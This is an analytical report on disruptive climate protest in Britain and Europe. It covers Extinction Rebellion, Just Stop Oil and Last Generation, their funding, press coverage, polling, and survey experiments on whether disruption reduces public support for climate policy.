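Coverage that moves opinion in different directions could explain why the country grew more divided over the protesters while its average view stayed the same. The *Daily Mail* result for the citizens' assembly is odd because the article never mentioned one. The researchers speculate that the newspaper's familiar style may have been enough to lower trust in ordinary people compared with government. A single article can't represent a newspaper, and this was also the only item that people read rather than watched.

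The gap between sympathy and participation is the most awkward result for Hallam's theory, which depends on spectators becoming participants. The activist video raised support for the disruption by 0.6 standard deviations but willingness to take part by only 0.1.

The experiment does not explain the rise in environmental concern, since none of the three items affected it. In the survey, too, concern rose no faster among people who had learned about Extinction Rebellion. Kenward and Brick still think the protests probably contributed, citing separate polling in which the share of Britons naming the environment among the country's top three issues rose from about 17% just before the blockades to about 27% afterwards. That increase is large, and its timing is consistent with their view. But the BBC broadcast a widely watched David Attenborough documentary on climate change on 18 April, during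 the blockades, and no before-and-after poll can separate its effect from that of the protests.

Extinction Rebellion paid for the study with an anonymous donation, and Kenward took part in the protests. The researchers published the data and registered their main analyses before running them, but they did not register the tests for growing division. Nearly half of the original panel had dropped out by the last survey. The study gives good grounds for doubting that ten days of blocked roads turned the public against environmental action, but much weaker grounds for thinking the blockades caused the rise in concern.

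### The retreat from disruption

Berglund and colleagues counted more than 4,000 mentions of Extinction Rebellion in British newspapers in April 2019, and the group never regained that momentum. Kenward and Brick cite research showing that its growth slowed after the Canning Town protest, and the pandemic followed within months. Members later blockaded oil refineries and smashed windows at a bank's headquarters, DW reports, but these were small-team actions that did nothing to overload the courts.

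At the turn of 2023, Extinction Rebellion UK (2023) published a statement headed "We Quit", saying it would "temporarily shift away from public disruption as a primary tactic" and "prioritise attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". It explained that very little had changed in four years and emissions were still rising, and that the state's criminalisation of protest made building a broad alliance a radical act in itself. The group also praised disruption for having raised the alarm.

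By then, people who still wanted to block roads could join Insulate Britain or Just Stop Oil, both offshoots of Extinction Rebellion, so the change of course reduced disruption on British streets less than the headline suggested.

Extinction Rebellion replaced mass arrest with the "Big One", a lawful gathering outside Parliament that began on 21 April 2023. The New York Review of Books reports that its organisers placed it in the tradition of the protests before Ukraine's Orange Revolution and the fall of the Berlin Wall. They hoped for 100,000 people, about 0.15% of the population. Press mentions of Extinction Rebellion rose that month, but Berglund and colleagues found that much smaller actions by Just Stop Oil overshadowed the event. Giving up mass arrest spared supporters a criminal record, but the government ignored the organisers' deadline for opening talks.

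Extinction Rebellion's Dutch branch had already blocked the A12 motorway in The Hague, beside the parliament and several ministries, to demand an end to fossil fuel subsidies. From 9 September 2023, its members returned every day for about a month. Police used water cannon and detained thousands of people, but soon released most of them without charge, which prevented the overload of the courts that co-founder Roger Hallam had counted on. On 10 October, the lower house voted to ask the government for plans to phase out the subsidies, and the branch suspended the daily blockades. It later blocked the motorway again when the subsidies remained.

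This is probably the closest any branch came to the sequence in Hallam's booklet. The Dutch protesters had a narrower demand than the British ones, and they blocked a road that ran past the people who could grant it. Still, parliament asked only for plans, and it voted six weeks before a general election, just after new estimates had put the subsidies at tens of billions of euros a year. Any of these factors could have influenced members' votes.

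### Extinction Rebellion UK in 2026

The "temporary" shift has lasted almost four years. The British group now says it aims its disruption at politicians, fossil fuel companies and the firms that finance, insure or lobby for them. Some members still risk arrest, though the group stresses that many choose not to. It has dropped the 2025 deadline from its demands and now calls on every part of society to act. Mobilising 3.5% of the population is still one of its stated principles, despite Chenoweth's cautions about the figure.

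The group's main autumn gathering, which Extinction Rebellion UK's *Get ready for Love & Rage* (2026) advertised as three days in London, had the modest aim of getting the government to publish its full assessment of how the loss of nature threatens national security. The government had released only a redacted version, after a freedom of information request. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Extinction Rebellion protesters take to the streets over government's secret climate crisis* (2026) describes the march on 14 September, in which people banged saucepans behind a giant casserole and twelve "Redacted Rebels" in white protective suits carried placards about the blacked-out document.

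The group has also supported other causes. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) lists it and a group called Pull The Plug as joint organisers of a march on 5 December, in which hundreds of people called for controls on AI and a halt to the expansion of data centres.

Hallam has also moved away from civil disobedience, partly because he has no choice. He received a five-year prison sentence, later cut to four, for helping to plan a Just Stop Oil protest, and is now out on licence. In *Who Will Lead the Future?*, he says that he would go back to prison if he even promoted civil disobedience, and that he is working to build a mass movement instead.

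## Small groups and publicity: Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

Just Stop Oil in Britain and Last Generation in Germany needed far fewer people than Extinction Rebellion, whose plan relied on thousands being willing to face arrest. A few dozen people, sometimes only two, would do something so provocative that the press had to report it, and the group would use the attention to push one narrow demand. Just Stop Oil demanded that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Ministers could grant that without handing power to a citizens' assembly or reaching net zero within six years, as Extinction Rebellion had demanded.

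### From oil terminals to Van Gogh

Just Stop Oil started with targets that matched its demand. In April 2022 its supporters blocked oil terminals, and by the organisers' tally police made more than 1,000 arrests, involving about 400 people, in less than a month. Margaret Klein Salamon, who then ran the Climate Emergency Fund, compared the protesters to a "nonviolent army" in *Just Stop Oil's 'spring uprising' protests funded by US philanthropists*, a Guardian article that the fund has reprinted. She was impressed that they had managed it with "not that many activists".

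Social Change Lab found that British Google searches for Just Stop Oil that spring peaked at only 3% of the record level for Extinction Rebellion. The researchers thought the war in Ukraine had crowded the protests out of the news.

In October 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters threw tomato soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in London's National Gallery and glued themselves to the wall. In *Just Stop Oil may be reviled*, Nadel, who leads Social Change Lab, quotes an activist who had once spent 36 hours locked to an oil tanker and had stood in Parliament Square for three days with 60,000 people. The activist said nothing came of either, but after a friend threw soup at a Van Gogh, the group was in the news for months. Nadel adds that the most disruptive and seemingly nonsensical actions usually get the most coverage.

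Salamon told Stanford Social Innovation Review that she found it frustrating when people asked why the group hadn't targeted fossil fuel infrastructure instead. The group had done so a few months earlier.

Just Stop Oil supporters climbed gantries over the M25 in November 2022. In the summer of 2023 they disrupted Wimbledon, the Ashes, the London Pride parade and the BBC Proms, and in June 2024 they threw orange cornstarch over Stonehenge.

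The tactic's weakness is that the target has no clear link to the demand. People who see a blocked oil terminal can guess what the protest is about, but those who see soup on Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* will learn that the protesters oppose new North Sea oil and gas licences only if reporters explain it.

### The A22 network and its money

Just Stop Oil and Last Generation belong to the A22 network, a group of campaigns that launched in 2022 and share this approach. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Seed funding for new movements* lists more than a dozen other members. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles campaign groups and their donors, lists projects in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and several European countries. Each campaign picks a demand to suit its country. Sweden's Återställ Våtmarker wants to restore wetlands, and Last Generation asked for lower speed limits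 and a fixed price for train tickets.

Small groups need few people, but some of them work on the campaign full time, so money matters. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the Climate Emergency Fund supplied roughly 90% of Just Stop Oil's funding in its first year and half in its second. Just Stop Oil also names Dale Vince, a British green energy businessman, and Adam McKay, an American film director, as large donors. The group says in *4.4 Billion Barrels Stopped*, its account of its success, that it spent about £5 million from 2022 until Labour's announcement on licences.

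The fund did not control the groups it paid for. Sarah Ezzy, one of its founders, said the fund had not known about the soup in advance. Ezzy and Aileen Getty, the oil heiress whose $600,000 started the fund, both left its board in 2023. Getty said the fund's move towards particular kinds of activism "just didn't align with my values".

### What the newspapers reported

Berglund and colleagues searched British print newspapers from March 2022 to March 2025 and found that Just Stop Oil got considerably more mentions than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth are large organisations that have campaigned for decades. Mentions of Just Stop Oil peaked in October 2022, after activists threw soup at Van Gogh's Sunflowers, and again in July 2023, when the group disrupted sporting and cultural events. Trials also made news, especially when a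 court jailed five activists in July 2024.

The tactic therefore brought the group publicity, but it was less successful at publicizing climate change. In the newspaper database that the researchers used, the most common subject label for articles mentioning Just Stop Oil was civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action. Tennis was listed as a subject almost as often as climate change.

The group had one unusual success, in the sports pages. In July 2023, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157 from 2021 to 2024. People who read only the sports pages were more likely than usual to come across the subject, though often under headlines about "eco-clowns".

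The *Daily Mail*, which has the highest paid circulation of any British newspaper, mentioned Just Stop Oil more than any other title. Between March 2023 and March 2025 it used the term "eco-zealots" in 792 of its 2,506 articles mentioning the group. It called people who sawed down cameras enforcing London's charge on polluting cars "activists" or "vigilantes", and quoted members of the public who called them heroes. Sawing down a camera is illegal and does more damage than sitting in a road, so Berglund and colleagues, who made the comparison, concluded that the newspaper objected to climate protest as such and not mainly to law-breaking.

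Activists faced hostile newspapers and were also quoted less often over time. The researchers read a random sample of sixty articles from April 2022 and June 2023. The great majority of the April articles quoted an activist. By June 2023, that proportion had roughly halved, while reporters were quoting many more politicians, members of the public and affected businesses. The quotes from the public and businesses were overwhelmingly negative.

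Even the *Guardian*, a friendly newspaper, stated Just Stop Oil's demand less often over time. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 articles mentioning the group stated clearly what it wanted. In June 2023, 2 of 34 did. By then the paper was writing more about measures to suppress the protests, the group's links with Vince and the Labour party, and an England cricketer who had carried an activist off the pitch.

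### How much of the message got through

About 14% of articles mentioning Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences. In late July 2023, near the height of the group's fame, Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people about it. Some 83% had heard of it, but only 17 people, or 7%, could say with reasonable accuracy what it was demanding. Many of the rest thought it wanted all fossil fuel use to stop at once, an easy mistake to make given its name. The sample was not representative of the country, but a representative one would probably also have shown that far more people had heard of the group than knew what it was demanding.

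The strongest evidence in the group's favour is the growth in newspaper coverage of licences. The number of articles on the subject, including those that didn't mention Just Stop Oil, rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. The rise followed a surge in mentions of Just Stop Oil, and coverage of the two tended to rise and fall together over the following months. Berglund and colleagues think this is unlikely to be pure coincidence, but accept that it doesn't prove causation.

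A rival explanation is that the parties themselves were fighting over licences. The *Sunday Times* reported Labour's plan to block new North Sea developments on its front page on 28 May 2023, Labour confirmed a ban on new licences in June, and on 31 July the government announced that it would issue more. Newspapers would have covered this dispute even if Just Stop Oil had not interrupted Wimbledon. The two explanations overlap, though, because ministers kept bringing the group into the argument. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, for example, called Labour the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil.

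The pattern also broke down in months with extremely high numbers of mentions of Just Stop Oil. Coverage of licences did not rise to match, because the news was about the group itself. This is a problem for Corporate Knights' *The legacy of Just Stop Oil is that disruptive tactics work*, in which George Ferns of the University of Bath argues that public anger is a measure of a protest's impact. Anger shows that people noticed the protesters, but it doesn't show whether they also noticed the policy, and most of them hadn't.

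### Unpopular, but with little sign of backfire

The earliest opinion data come from three surveys of about 2,000 people each, which YouGov ran for Social Change Lab on 29 March, 9 April and 19 April 2022. The first came before the oil terminal blockades, the second during them and the third after most had ended. Extinction Rebellion was also protesting in April, so the surveys measure the combined effect of both groups.

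By the last survey, 63% of people said they knew of Just Stop Oil's protests. 18% supported them and 56% opposed them. Yet average support for the group's aims, which the questions described without naming the group, barely changed, from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. Concern about climate change did not measurably change either.

The one possible gain was in people's willingness to act. The share who said they were likely to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. After adjusting for the number of tests they ran, the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a change this large about 9% of the time, above the usual cut-off of 5%. They reported it as weak evidence, which seems right. They also estimated that the rise amounted to 1.7 million extra people, but they appear to have applied it to the whole population, including children. Respondents were no more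 willing to take part in civil disobedience, so there was little sign of new recruits for Just Stop Oil itself.

These surveys are good evidence against a large backfire, but they were taken in a spring when the group was obscure and targeted oil terminals. By the time of the 2023 polls, it had also thrown soup at a painting and protested in stadiums. In a survey that YouGov ran for Berglund and colleagues that summer, 16% of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, compared with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives. In the same survey, 82% of the public and 74% of people who had voted Conservative in 2019 agreed that climate change is an important issue. In YouGov's regular polling, worry about the climate stayed high throughout the campaign.

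For a while, public opinion moved against Just Stop Oil's demand for a ban on new oil and gas licences. In May 2023, more people supported a ban than opposed it. In June the two sides were level, and by July opponents were ahead. On 31 July, when YouGov asked a slightly different question, 42% thought the government was right to issue new licences and 27% thought it was wrong. By February 2025, supporters of a ban were ahead again by about the same margin as in May 2023.

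Berglund and colleagues argue that the government caused the drop, although the timing alone would suggest that Just Stop Oil's protests had backfired, since the group was highly visible in those months. Most of the people who changed their minds had voted Conservative in 2019, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards a ban. Conservative ministers were telling their supporters that new licences would make Britain less dependent on imports, particularly from Russia. Opinion returned to roughly its earlier level once licences were no longer in the headlines.

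The researchers add that Just Stop Oil is unlikely to have turned people against a ban if they didn't know the group was demanding it. This part of the argument is weaker, because a voter who had never read the group's demands could still have heard a minister describe Labour's ban as Just Stop Oil's idea, and might have liked it less for that reason. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that presented the policy with and without the group's name.

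Between a fifth and a third of respondents answered "don't know" in these polls. Many people had no settled view on licences, which helps explain why a few weeks of party argument could shift the figures and why the shift didn't last.

### Last Generation and the German press

Last Generation demanded a lower speed limit and blocked roads, including exits from Berlin's A100 motorway. Its protests were more closely related to its demand than Just Stop Oil's throwing of soup at a painting, but its media coverage was no more favourable.

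Hendrik Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames*, compared how German news media covered Last Generation and Fridays for Future. They used software to identify frames (the ways articles present an issue) and the emotions in the wording, then checked and refined the results by reading. All types of outlet emphasised extremism and crime when covering Last Generation, whereas quality newspapers, at least, discussed Fridays for Future in terms of climate justice.

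Coverage depended on an outlet's politics as well as a group's tactics. Conservative and right-wing outlets, from the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* to the tabloid *Bild*, used the angriest language, even about Fridays for Future, which wasn't blocking roads. Last Generation could probably have softened its coverage by using milder tactics, but not in every newspaper.

Meyer and colleagues also studied the social media platform X and found that disruptive actions such as gluing hands to roads set off much stronger reactions, and that right-wing users spread most of the insults.

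Meyer suspects that road blocks did real harm in Germany because many Germans treat the car as a "sacred cow", so blocking one offends them much as violence would offend people elsewhere. The research on news coverage can't establish this, because the researchers didn't survey readers to find out whether angry articles changed their minds.

### Did Just Stop Oil win?

On 27 March 2025, Just Stop Oil announced that it would be "hanging up the hi-vis" after a last protest in April. Hannah Hunt, one of its members, said outside Downing Street that ending new oil and gas was now government policy. *Just Stop Oil to hang up the hi vis* quotes her as calling the group "one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history".

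Just Stop Oil's account of the turning point doesn't fit the dates. It says Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, "bowed to increasing pressure" in the summer of 2023, while the group was marching through London every day.

| Date | Labour's position | Just Stop Oil |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Starmer promises a "hard-edged timetable" for ending North Sea exploration | Does not exist yet |
| January 2023 | Starmer rules out new oil and gas investment, including in the North Sea | Has blocked terminals, thrown soup and climbed the M25's gantries |
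| June 2023 | Labour promises no new licences but will honour existing ones | Marches slowly through London |
| July 2024 | Labour wins the election with that promise in its manifesto | Five activists go to prison |

Starmer had announced the policy before the daily marches, so they can't have caused it. The 2021 statement appears in Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*, which disputes opponents' description of the ban as a "Just Stop Oil plan". Reuters' *Davos 2023-Starmer says no new UK oil and gas investment* (2023) reports the second statement, made to the World Economic Forum five months before the summer the group describes. Drill or Drop's *Labour to phase out onshore oil and gas* (2023) gives the terms of the June promise.

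The group's case would be stronger if it rested on 2022, when Labour went from promising a timetable to ruling out new investment in the same months that Just Stop Oil became a household name. But Labour had other reasons to move. In 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, had published a route to net zero by 2050 that needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. *Labour will end North Sea oil and gas investment*, published by the chamber of commerce (AGCC) in Aberdeen, the centre of Britain's oil industry, notes that the Scottish Government had just proposed a "presumption" against further exploration. By the group's own account, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish and Welsh nationalists already backed its demand.

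Respectable organisations also wanted the ban. More than 140, including Friends of the Earth, Christian Aid and the bird charity RSPB, signed a letter thanking Starmer for it, according to The Independent's *Labour right to block new North Sea oil and gas*. Labour also had good reason to keep its distance from Just Stop Oil, which both Starmer and his shadow chancellor, Rachel Reeves, called "pathetic". Their criticism is weak evidence that the group had no influence, because politicians who had given in to an unpopular group would be unlikely to admit it. Just Stop Oil's own members and the Conservatives were the keenest to credit the group with Labour's policy.

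The group concedes that it was not solely responsible, but calls it "undeniable" that the others would not have come close without it. Berglund and colleagues think it impossible to say whether any party would have acted differently without the group. They credit it with helping to make licences a prominent political issue, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that. Luck also played a part. A Conservative bill to require new licensing every year lapsed only because Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called an early election.

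Just Stop Oil also claims to have kept 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground. It used official estimates of what remains under the North Sea, found 6.4 billion barrels that companies could still develop, and counted the 4.4 billion in unlicensed areas. With spending of £5 million, this implies a cost of just over a quarter of a penny per tonne of carbon dioxide, which is suspiciously low. The total includes undiscovered oil. It also assumes that companies would otherwise have extracted every barrel, that no other country will pump more to make up the difference, and that no later government will lift the ban.

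A further claim, that the courts had "ruled new oil and gas licences unlawful", overstates rulings on particular projects. These projects included oil drilling in Surrey and a coal mine in Cumbria, according to Blooloop's *Just Stop Oil end street protests*.

In a Sky News report reproduced in Gold Radio's *Direct action group Just Stop Oil holds final protest*, Berglund said that tougher policing and low popularity might have had more to do with the group's decision to stop than success did. By the group's own count, more than 3,000 arrests had been made and more than 100 people had been sent to prison. Its large donations had also dried up, leaving it reliant on small ones from a core of only about 2,000 monthly donors.

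### The groups in 2026

The narrow demand that had made victory possible left out fields that were already licensed. Labour had promised no new licences, but companies already held them for Rosebank and Jackdaw, two undeveloped North Sea fields. When Andy Burnham became prime minister and considered letting both go ahead, Just Stop Oil returned with its September road block outside Parliament. The protest coincided with his first prime minister's questions, and some supporters glued themselves to the road, leaving one lane open for ambulances. Socialist Worker's *Just Stop Oil returns, data centre campaign hots up* (2026) reports 62 arrests.

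Huck reports that the group now wants the government to reject all further oil and gas developments and support an international treaty phasing out fossil fuels. This closes the gap but gives up much of the original design, because no minister can deliver a treaty by withholding a signature.

The protest didn't stop Jackdaw, which the government approved seven weeks later. According to Montague's *'A betrayal of all of our futures'* (2026), supporters of Jackdaw and Rosebank say the fields are consistent with Labour's manifesto because neither is "new", as the applications went in before Labour took office. The government has not yet decided on Rosebank. On 3 December, with Labour MPs split, Burnham said a decision would come "soon", according to PoliticsHome's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026).

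While it was still active, Just Stop Oil became one of four groups under a coordinating body called Umbrella, alongside Youth Demand, Assemble and Robin Hood, at a meeting in Birmingham in January 2024, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. None of the other three has matched its fame. By August 2026 there was very little climate protest in Britain, and *Where Are the Climate Protests?* (Mortimer, 2026) reported the human rights group Liberty's view that new protest laws were silencing the movement.

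Last Generation stopped gluing people to roads in early 2024 and became New Generation the following year. The University of Hamburg's summary describes the new name as a deliberate change of strategy, which might help the group escape its reputation and get people talking about the climate again. Changing a name is easy, but journalists can still call the group "formerly Last Generation".

The Climate Emergency Fund is looking for successors to Just Stop Oil and Last Generation. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the fund's largest project in 2026 as a start-up-style incubator, in which experienced organisers coach small teams that hope to found the next national or international climate movement. Philip Eubanks, who was due to take over from Salamon in March, wants movements in which "regular everyday people can see themselves", although Just Stop Oil became famous without being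 one.

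## How disruptive protest changes the attitudes of people who hear about it

Most people hear about groups like Just Stop Oil and Last Generation only through the news, so much of the evidence on whether disruptive protest backfires comes from survey experiments.

Experiments on disruptive protest appear to contradict each other because the researchers asked different questions. Participants almost always think worse of people who block roads than of people who march. Whether they also turn against the protesters' demand, or against climate policy in general, varies from one experiment to the next. None of the climate experiments described below found that hearing about disruptive protest made people worry less about the climate.

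### Six experiments on the activist's dilemma

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) set out the activist's dilemma in a paper of that name, which reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants learned about more or less extreme protests, with actions such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The researchers called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so the term also covers acts that go further than disruptive protest.

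In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less, so the tactics backfired in the strict sense. These effects hardly depended on participants' ideology or their prior views on the issue.

The researchers traced the loss of support to identification, the sense of being like, or belonging with, a group. In the last three experiments they tested a longer chain, in which people judge the extreme protest immoral, feel less emotional connection to the movement as a result, and so identify with it less and support it less. The answers fitted this sequence but can't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned which protest people heard about, not whether they judged it immoral. Someone who had already stopped liking a movement might call its tactics immoral for that reason.

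These early studies were mostly of Americans, and few researchers had run experiments on climate protest. Most of the newer studies are European, and their results are more mixed.

### What people think of the protesters

Marches and road blocks are hard to compare because they usually differ in size, place, legality and who they affect. To get around this, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, wrote a fictional news report about a climate protest near the Ministry of Transport in Berlin, which has a park on one side and a street on the other. One group of participants read that the activists had demonstrated in the park, and another that they had blocked the street. A third group read about the same blockade, but with a driver using force against a protester.

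The 1,698 participants rated their support for the activists' actions from 1 to 11. Support averaged 8.0 for the park protest and 5.9 for the road blockade. The midpoint of the scale is 6, so moving the protest from the park to the road reduced average support from clear approval to close to neutral.

The driver's intervention made little difference, and the average rating was 5.6. Joly and colleagues had expected the intervention to win the activists some sympathy, as violence against civil rights marchers did in the United States. They kept the violence mild for ethical reasons, so a more brutal attack might have a different effect. Green party voters, the activists' natural allies, rated the blockade lower when a driver intervened.

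Nylund and colleagues found a similar penalty with a stronger contrast, between a rally with placards and a blockade with spray paint. As in the American chain of effects, participants in both the Australian and British samples thought the blockaders more immoral, felt less connected to them, identified with them less and supported their group less.

Anthropocene Magazine reports that the target made no difference. People judged a blockade of a fossil fuel company's headquarters much like one of a shopping centre or department store. Nylund suggests that participants saw the company's employees, like the shoppers, as ordinary people who had done little wrong. In Badullovich's American survey, by contrast, the target mattered a good deal.

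Attacking art may reduce support even more. In *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, Mannoni (2026) had about half of 1,004 Italians read a real news agency report about activists throwing soup at the Mona Lisa in January 2024. More than four in five of those who read it disapproved of the tactic.

### Do people turn against the demand?

The largest of the climate experiments did find that protest can reduce support for climate policy. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered survey of a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The survey compared a control group with people who learned about one of four protests. From least to most extreme, these were a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure.

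The researchers then measured support for the activist group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies to cut emissions, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The extreme protests lowered all three compared with the control group, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the drop. The researchers found no sign that a more moderate group benefited.

This is the strongest evidence that disruptive climate protest can reduce support for climate policy, but it doesn't show that the reduction is large. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which is half the size usually considered small.

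In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, people supported the demands about equally whether the activists had stood in the park or blocked the street. The blockade also did not change how likely people were to vote for any of the main parties. Joly and colleagues recruited participants through social media and an email list, and their sample was 67% male and further to the left than Germany as a whole. When they looked separately at women, right-leaning voters and regular drivers, they generally found the same pattern. But volunteers for a university survey may have firmer opinions than most people, which would make their views harder to shift.

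Clara Vandeweerdt of the University of Copenhagen studied how people responded to news coverage of two real protests, a motorway blockade in Denmark and the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. Some participants read an article about the protest before answering questions, and the rest answered without reading one. The Danish activists opposed the construction of new motorways, but people who read about them became more likely to support it, according to the university's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025). Vandeweerdt describes the backlash as small, and much smaller than the gain in attention. For a group campaigning only against one road, though, even a small loss of support for its demand could matter more than the attention.

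She and a colleague later ran a trial using 100 real British articles and found a slight rise in policy support instead. They asked participants about three broad environmental policies, including the plan to phase out new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, whereas the questions in the earlier study were about the protesters' demands.

### What the percentages in the British trial mean

Vandeweerdt and her colleague report the changes in the later trial as percentages, which could mean either relative changes or percentage points. They give a rise of 13% in the share of people naming the environment as a top problem, from a starting level of 13%. A relative rise of that size would bring the share to less than 15%, while a rise of 13 percentage points would double it to about 26%.

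The researchers must be reporting the rise in percentage points. With 2,573 readers and 649 people who read nothing, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly three points. A relative increase would amount to less than two points, yet the researchers list the result as outside the margin of error. The same reasoning applies to environmentalist identity, for which they report a fall of 5% from a starting level of 54%.

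| Measure | No article | After one article |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top problem | 13% | about 26% |
| Supports three environmental policies, on average | 47% | about 50% |
| Agrees "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | about 49% |

The policy result is the least certain of the three. In a simple comparison of these two groups, a three-point gap from 47% would fall within the margin of error of just over four points. The researchers probably used a finer scale than a yes-or-no question or adjusted for differences between participants, either of which can make an estimate more precise. They call their results preliminary, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one until they publish the full analysis.

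They still consider it the more important result, because salience fluctuates easily and a small lasting gain in policy support would be worth more. They explain the fall in environmentalist identity by suggesting that someone who has just read about activists being arrested may take the question to mean "are you like these people?" and answer no without caring any less about the environment. This is plausible, but readers whose environmentalist identity fell more also showed a smaller rise in policy support, so the loss doesn't look entirely harmless.

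### What people do with their money

Saying in a survey that you support climate policy costs nothing, so two teams gave participants real money and observed how they used it. In *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026), 1,907 people in the UK earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of digits. They then read a short news-style report about climate activists who used either moderate or radical tactics, and decided how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity.

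Participants rated the radical tactics much lower than the moderate ones, averaging 42 versus 58 for acceptability and 34 versus 45 for effectiveness on scales from 0 to 100. Yet people who had read about radical tactics donated almost as much of their earnings (20.9%) as those who had read about moderate tactics (22.1%). This difference of 1.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a drop of two or three points, but it rules out a collapse in giving.

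Mannoni offered each participant a one-euro bonus, which they could keep or give to one of three environmental organisations, and 235 people donated it. Reading about the *Mona Lisa* protest had no measurable effect on that choice, on which party people intended to vote for, or on whether they thought the government should protect the environment even if taxes went up.

The donations were only indirectly related to the protests. Mannoni chose organisations that had not played a prominent part in the museum protests, and Bechtoldt and colleagues point out that giving to a climate charity isn't the same as backing an activist group or a law. Their results suggest that irritation with protesters doesn't spread to everyone who works on the climate, but they don't show how people would vote on the protesters' own demand.

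### Concern and salience

General concern about climate change is hard to shift. In both of Vandeweerdt's studies, neither concern nor people's willingness to act changed. In Italy, Mannoni measured concern in several ways, from worry about climate change to the belief that environmental threats are exaggerated, and found no effect on any of these measures.

Nylund's British participants are the exception. Those who read about the blockade were more concerned, and more inclined to take action, than those who read about the rally. Nylund was surprised that support for the cause didn't fall, as it had in earlier studies of other movements. He suggests that the public may separate climate activists from the problem of climate change more clearly than it separates, say, animal rights activists from animal rights. He also suggests that so many people may already accept the need for climate action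 that an annoying protest can't change their minds.

Mannoni found that readers who endorsed throwing soup at the *Mona Lisa*, or were unsure about it, were more worried about the climate and more willing to join a protest than the control group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the control group also included people who would have hated the protest. Readers who could tolerate it were probably more worried about the climate to begin with.

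The experiments agree more closely about salience. According to the university's account of Vandeweerdt's first study, people who had read about a protest were "10 to 19 percent more likely" to name climate change as a major issue. The account doesn't give a starting level, and its wording could mean either percentage points or relative changes. The figures are probably percentage points, because the later trial found a rise of 13 percentage points.

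A gain that size is impressive, but the comparison may make disruption look more effective than it is. The control groups read nothing, so the experiments can't separate the effect of reading about a disruptive protest from the effect of reading any article about the environment. Someone who had just read about a flood or a new wind farm might also have been quicker to think of the environment when asked for the country's top problems. Activists would reply that there would have been no article without the protest, but experiments on readers can't test what editors would have published.

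### Why the results conflict

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) observe in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* that studies finding harm from disruptive protest have mostly used fictional activist groups in laboratory-style experiments, while studies finding no harm, or some benefit, have more often looked at real groups or events. They suggest that the two kinds of study capture people's reactions at different stages. An unfamiliar group may annoy people at first, but the annoyance could fade as its protests become familiar.

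The experiments fit this pattern only loosely.

| Study | What people read about | Compared with | View of protesters | Demand or policy | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French experiment | One of four protests | Control group | Worse | Less support | – |
| Joly and colleagues | Fictional road block | Protest in a park | Worse | No change in support for demands | – |
| Nylund and colleagues, UK | Described blockade with spray paint | Rally with placards | Worse | No loss of support for climate action | Higher |
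| Vandeweerdt, first study | Real motorway and snooker protests | No article | – | Less support for the specific demand | No change |
| Vandeweerdt, later trial | 100 real articles | No article | Fewer people identify as environmentalists | Slightly more support for broad policies | No change |
| Mannoni | Real report on the *Mona Lisa* | No article | Most readers disapproved | No change | No change |

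Joly and Nylund used made-up protests and found no damage to the cause, while Vandeweerdt's first study used real protests and found some damage. How realistic the protest reports were can't fully explain the difference.

The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Comparison with a control group that reads nothing measures the whole effect of reading about a blockade, while comparison with a group that reads about a march measures only what blocking the road adds to marching. The two comparisons can give opposite results. If both a rally and a blockade made people more concerned, but the blockade did so more, Nylund's design would record only the difference between them. If both put people off, it would not measure the effect they shared.

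Experiments that compare a blockade with a march also hide the march's main weakness. The experimenter makes everyone read about the march, but outside the laboratory many people would never hear of it. Vandeweerdt says that even a large peaceful march struggles to get into the news. But *The power of protest in the media*, by Scheuch, Ortiz and Shreedhar, found that legal climate protests in the UK received more coverage than illegal ones, and that the coverage was more favourable. The snooker protest and the "Big One" may therefore not be typical.

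Vandeweerdt's two studies probably disagree because the researchers worded the policy question more narrowly in the Danish study than in the British one. The Danish protesters objected to new motorways, so a reader could punish them by supporting the road. The British articles were mostly about Just Stop Oil, whose demand concerned oil and gas licences. A reader who disliked the group could still favour phasing out petrol cars without feeling that this rewarded it. This explanation doesn't work for France, where people turned against fairly broad climate policies, including a tax on unpopular companies.

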